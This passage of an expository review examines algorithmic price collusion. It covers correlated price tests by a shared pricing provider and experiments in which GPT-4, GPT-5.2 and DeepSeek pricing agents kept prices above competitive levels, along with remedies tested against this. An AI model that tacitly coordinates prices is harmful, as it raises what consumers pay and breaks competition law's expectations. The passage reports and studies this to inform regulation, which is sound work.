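Correlated learning could make this test misleading. If only one seller in the example market uses the provider's software, and its rival's price is unrelated to the software's price tests, the software estimates the slope correctly and both sellers' prices can settle at 0.4. If the second seller independently buys the same software, and half of the price tests follow a shared draw, both prices end at 0.533. The adopters' price rises as more sellers adopt the software, even though nobody coordinated adoption. A court would need to examine how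 the software tests prices before treating such a rise as evidence of an agreement.

Clients also rarely know what they would have earned with different software. They are more likely to compare profits before and after adoption, and a rise from 0.144 to 0.192 would make the software look good. A provider paid a share of its clients' profits would also earn a third more at the high price. This could happen without the provider intending it, because it may have no commercial reason to look for a mistake that raises its clients' profits.

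A provider has only a limited legal reason to avoid correlating its clients' price tests. Hovenkamp reports that California's amended antitrust law covers anyone who distributes a common pricing algorithm and coerces another person into adopting its recommended price, but a provider whose default settings happen to correlate its clients' tests has not coerced anyone.

### Agents built on language models

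Some newer pricing agents use a large language model, a program trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. In each period, the model receives a written prompt containing the seller's goal, recent prices and profits, and its own earlier notes, and returns a price. It keeps no table of values, and its internal parameters do not change between periods. It therefore has no direct equivalent of the outdated estimates that trap Q-learners, although its earlier notes can still be wrong.

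Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 periods. The agents saw both sellers' past prices. The researchers tested two prompts that asked for the highest long-run profit. The first repeated that goal, while the second mentioned that undercutting usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts and higher with the first. When the researchers repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-monopoly price of 1.92.

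The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues restarted earlier runs from a chosen period and replaced the agent's plans with a warning about price wars. The next price rose by 0.039 on average. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered it by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but prices moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the inserted text mattered. Both effects were modest, at less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices.

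The agents' behaviour was also weakly consistent with reward and punishment. With the first prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by an agent's cut of about 0.01 in the next period. With the second prompt, the agent's cut was about 0.002. An ordinary competitor would also partly match a price cut, so these figures alone do not establish punishment.

Ignorance about demand is less likely to explain high prices among these agents than among bandit algorithms. Before seeing any market data, agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. A UCB program can learn that undercutting is profitable only if it lowers its price while its rival does not. A language model has that information from the start, along with whatever it learned about price wars in training. Copies of one model share these expectations from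 the first period, which is another way a common provider can align its clients' pricing.

Language models can also write pricing rules that other software carries out. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) tests this by having three open language models choose complete pricing algorithms at the start of each repeated game. If rival sellers ask the same model for a rule and receive the same rule, the earlier results on identical programs could apply.

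### Copies, mixed pairs and randomness

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much high prices depend on the agents being similar. The agents ran on an open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, in a market with the same demand as the one above. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

| Sellers | Final price above 1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 22% |
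| One patient agent, one concerned only with current profit | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learner | 2% to 8% |
| Three identical agents | 36% |
| Five identical agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data and type of algorithm brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not. In the pairs of unequal size, the larger model led and the smaller one followed. No condition paired comparable language models from different developers, so the table does not isolate the effect of a common provider. The Q-learner is also a weak stand-in for a rival's software, because the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

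The figure for five sellers is low partly because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand settings, their formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, so the five agents still priced about 15 percent above that. For three sellers, the formula gives a joint-monopoly price of 2.00, exactly the average price the three agents reached.

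*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) notes that most earlier work tests copies of a model with the same set-up against each other. This makes it hard to tell how much of the price increase comes from the model itself and how much from competing against a copy. Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts in one experiment and still found prices above the competitive level, but both agents used GPT-4.

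Neither Fish and colleagues nor Keppo and colleagues report varying the randomness shared between copies or the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Fish and colleagues kept the temperature at 1, which leaves considerable randomness. Cao and Hu predict that setting it near zero, as firms often do to get consistent answers, makes high prices more likely, but neither experiment tests this.

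The experiments suggest that letting sellers see their rivals' prices, one remedy for learning mistakes, could backfire with language models. A seller that fits a demand line makes a smaller error when it can see all its rivals' prices. But Keppo and colleagues found that hiding the rival's past prices from one agent cut the price increase from 22 to 7 percent. They explain this with the theory of threats, in which an agent that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it. They did not test the case in which neither agent can see the other's prices, where the omitted-variable mistake would be strongest.

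Changing the agents' instructions or incentives can also lower prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-prompt experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker effects. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first prompt and 29 percent with the second. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not always to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices with the first prompt close to that level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. A provider can write the warning itself, but the other two remedies require a regulator or a new competitor.
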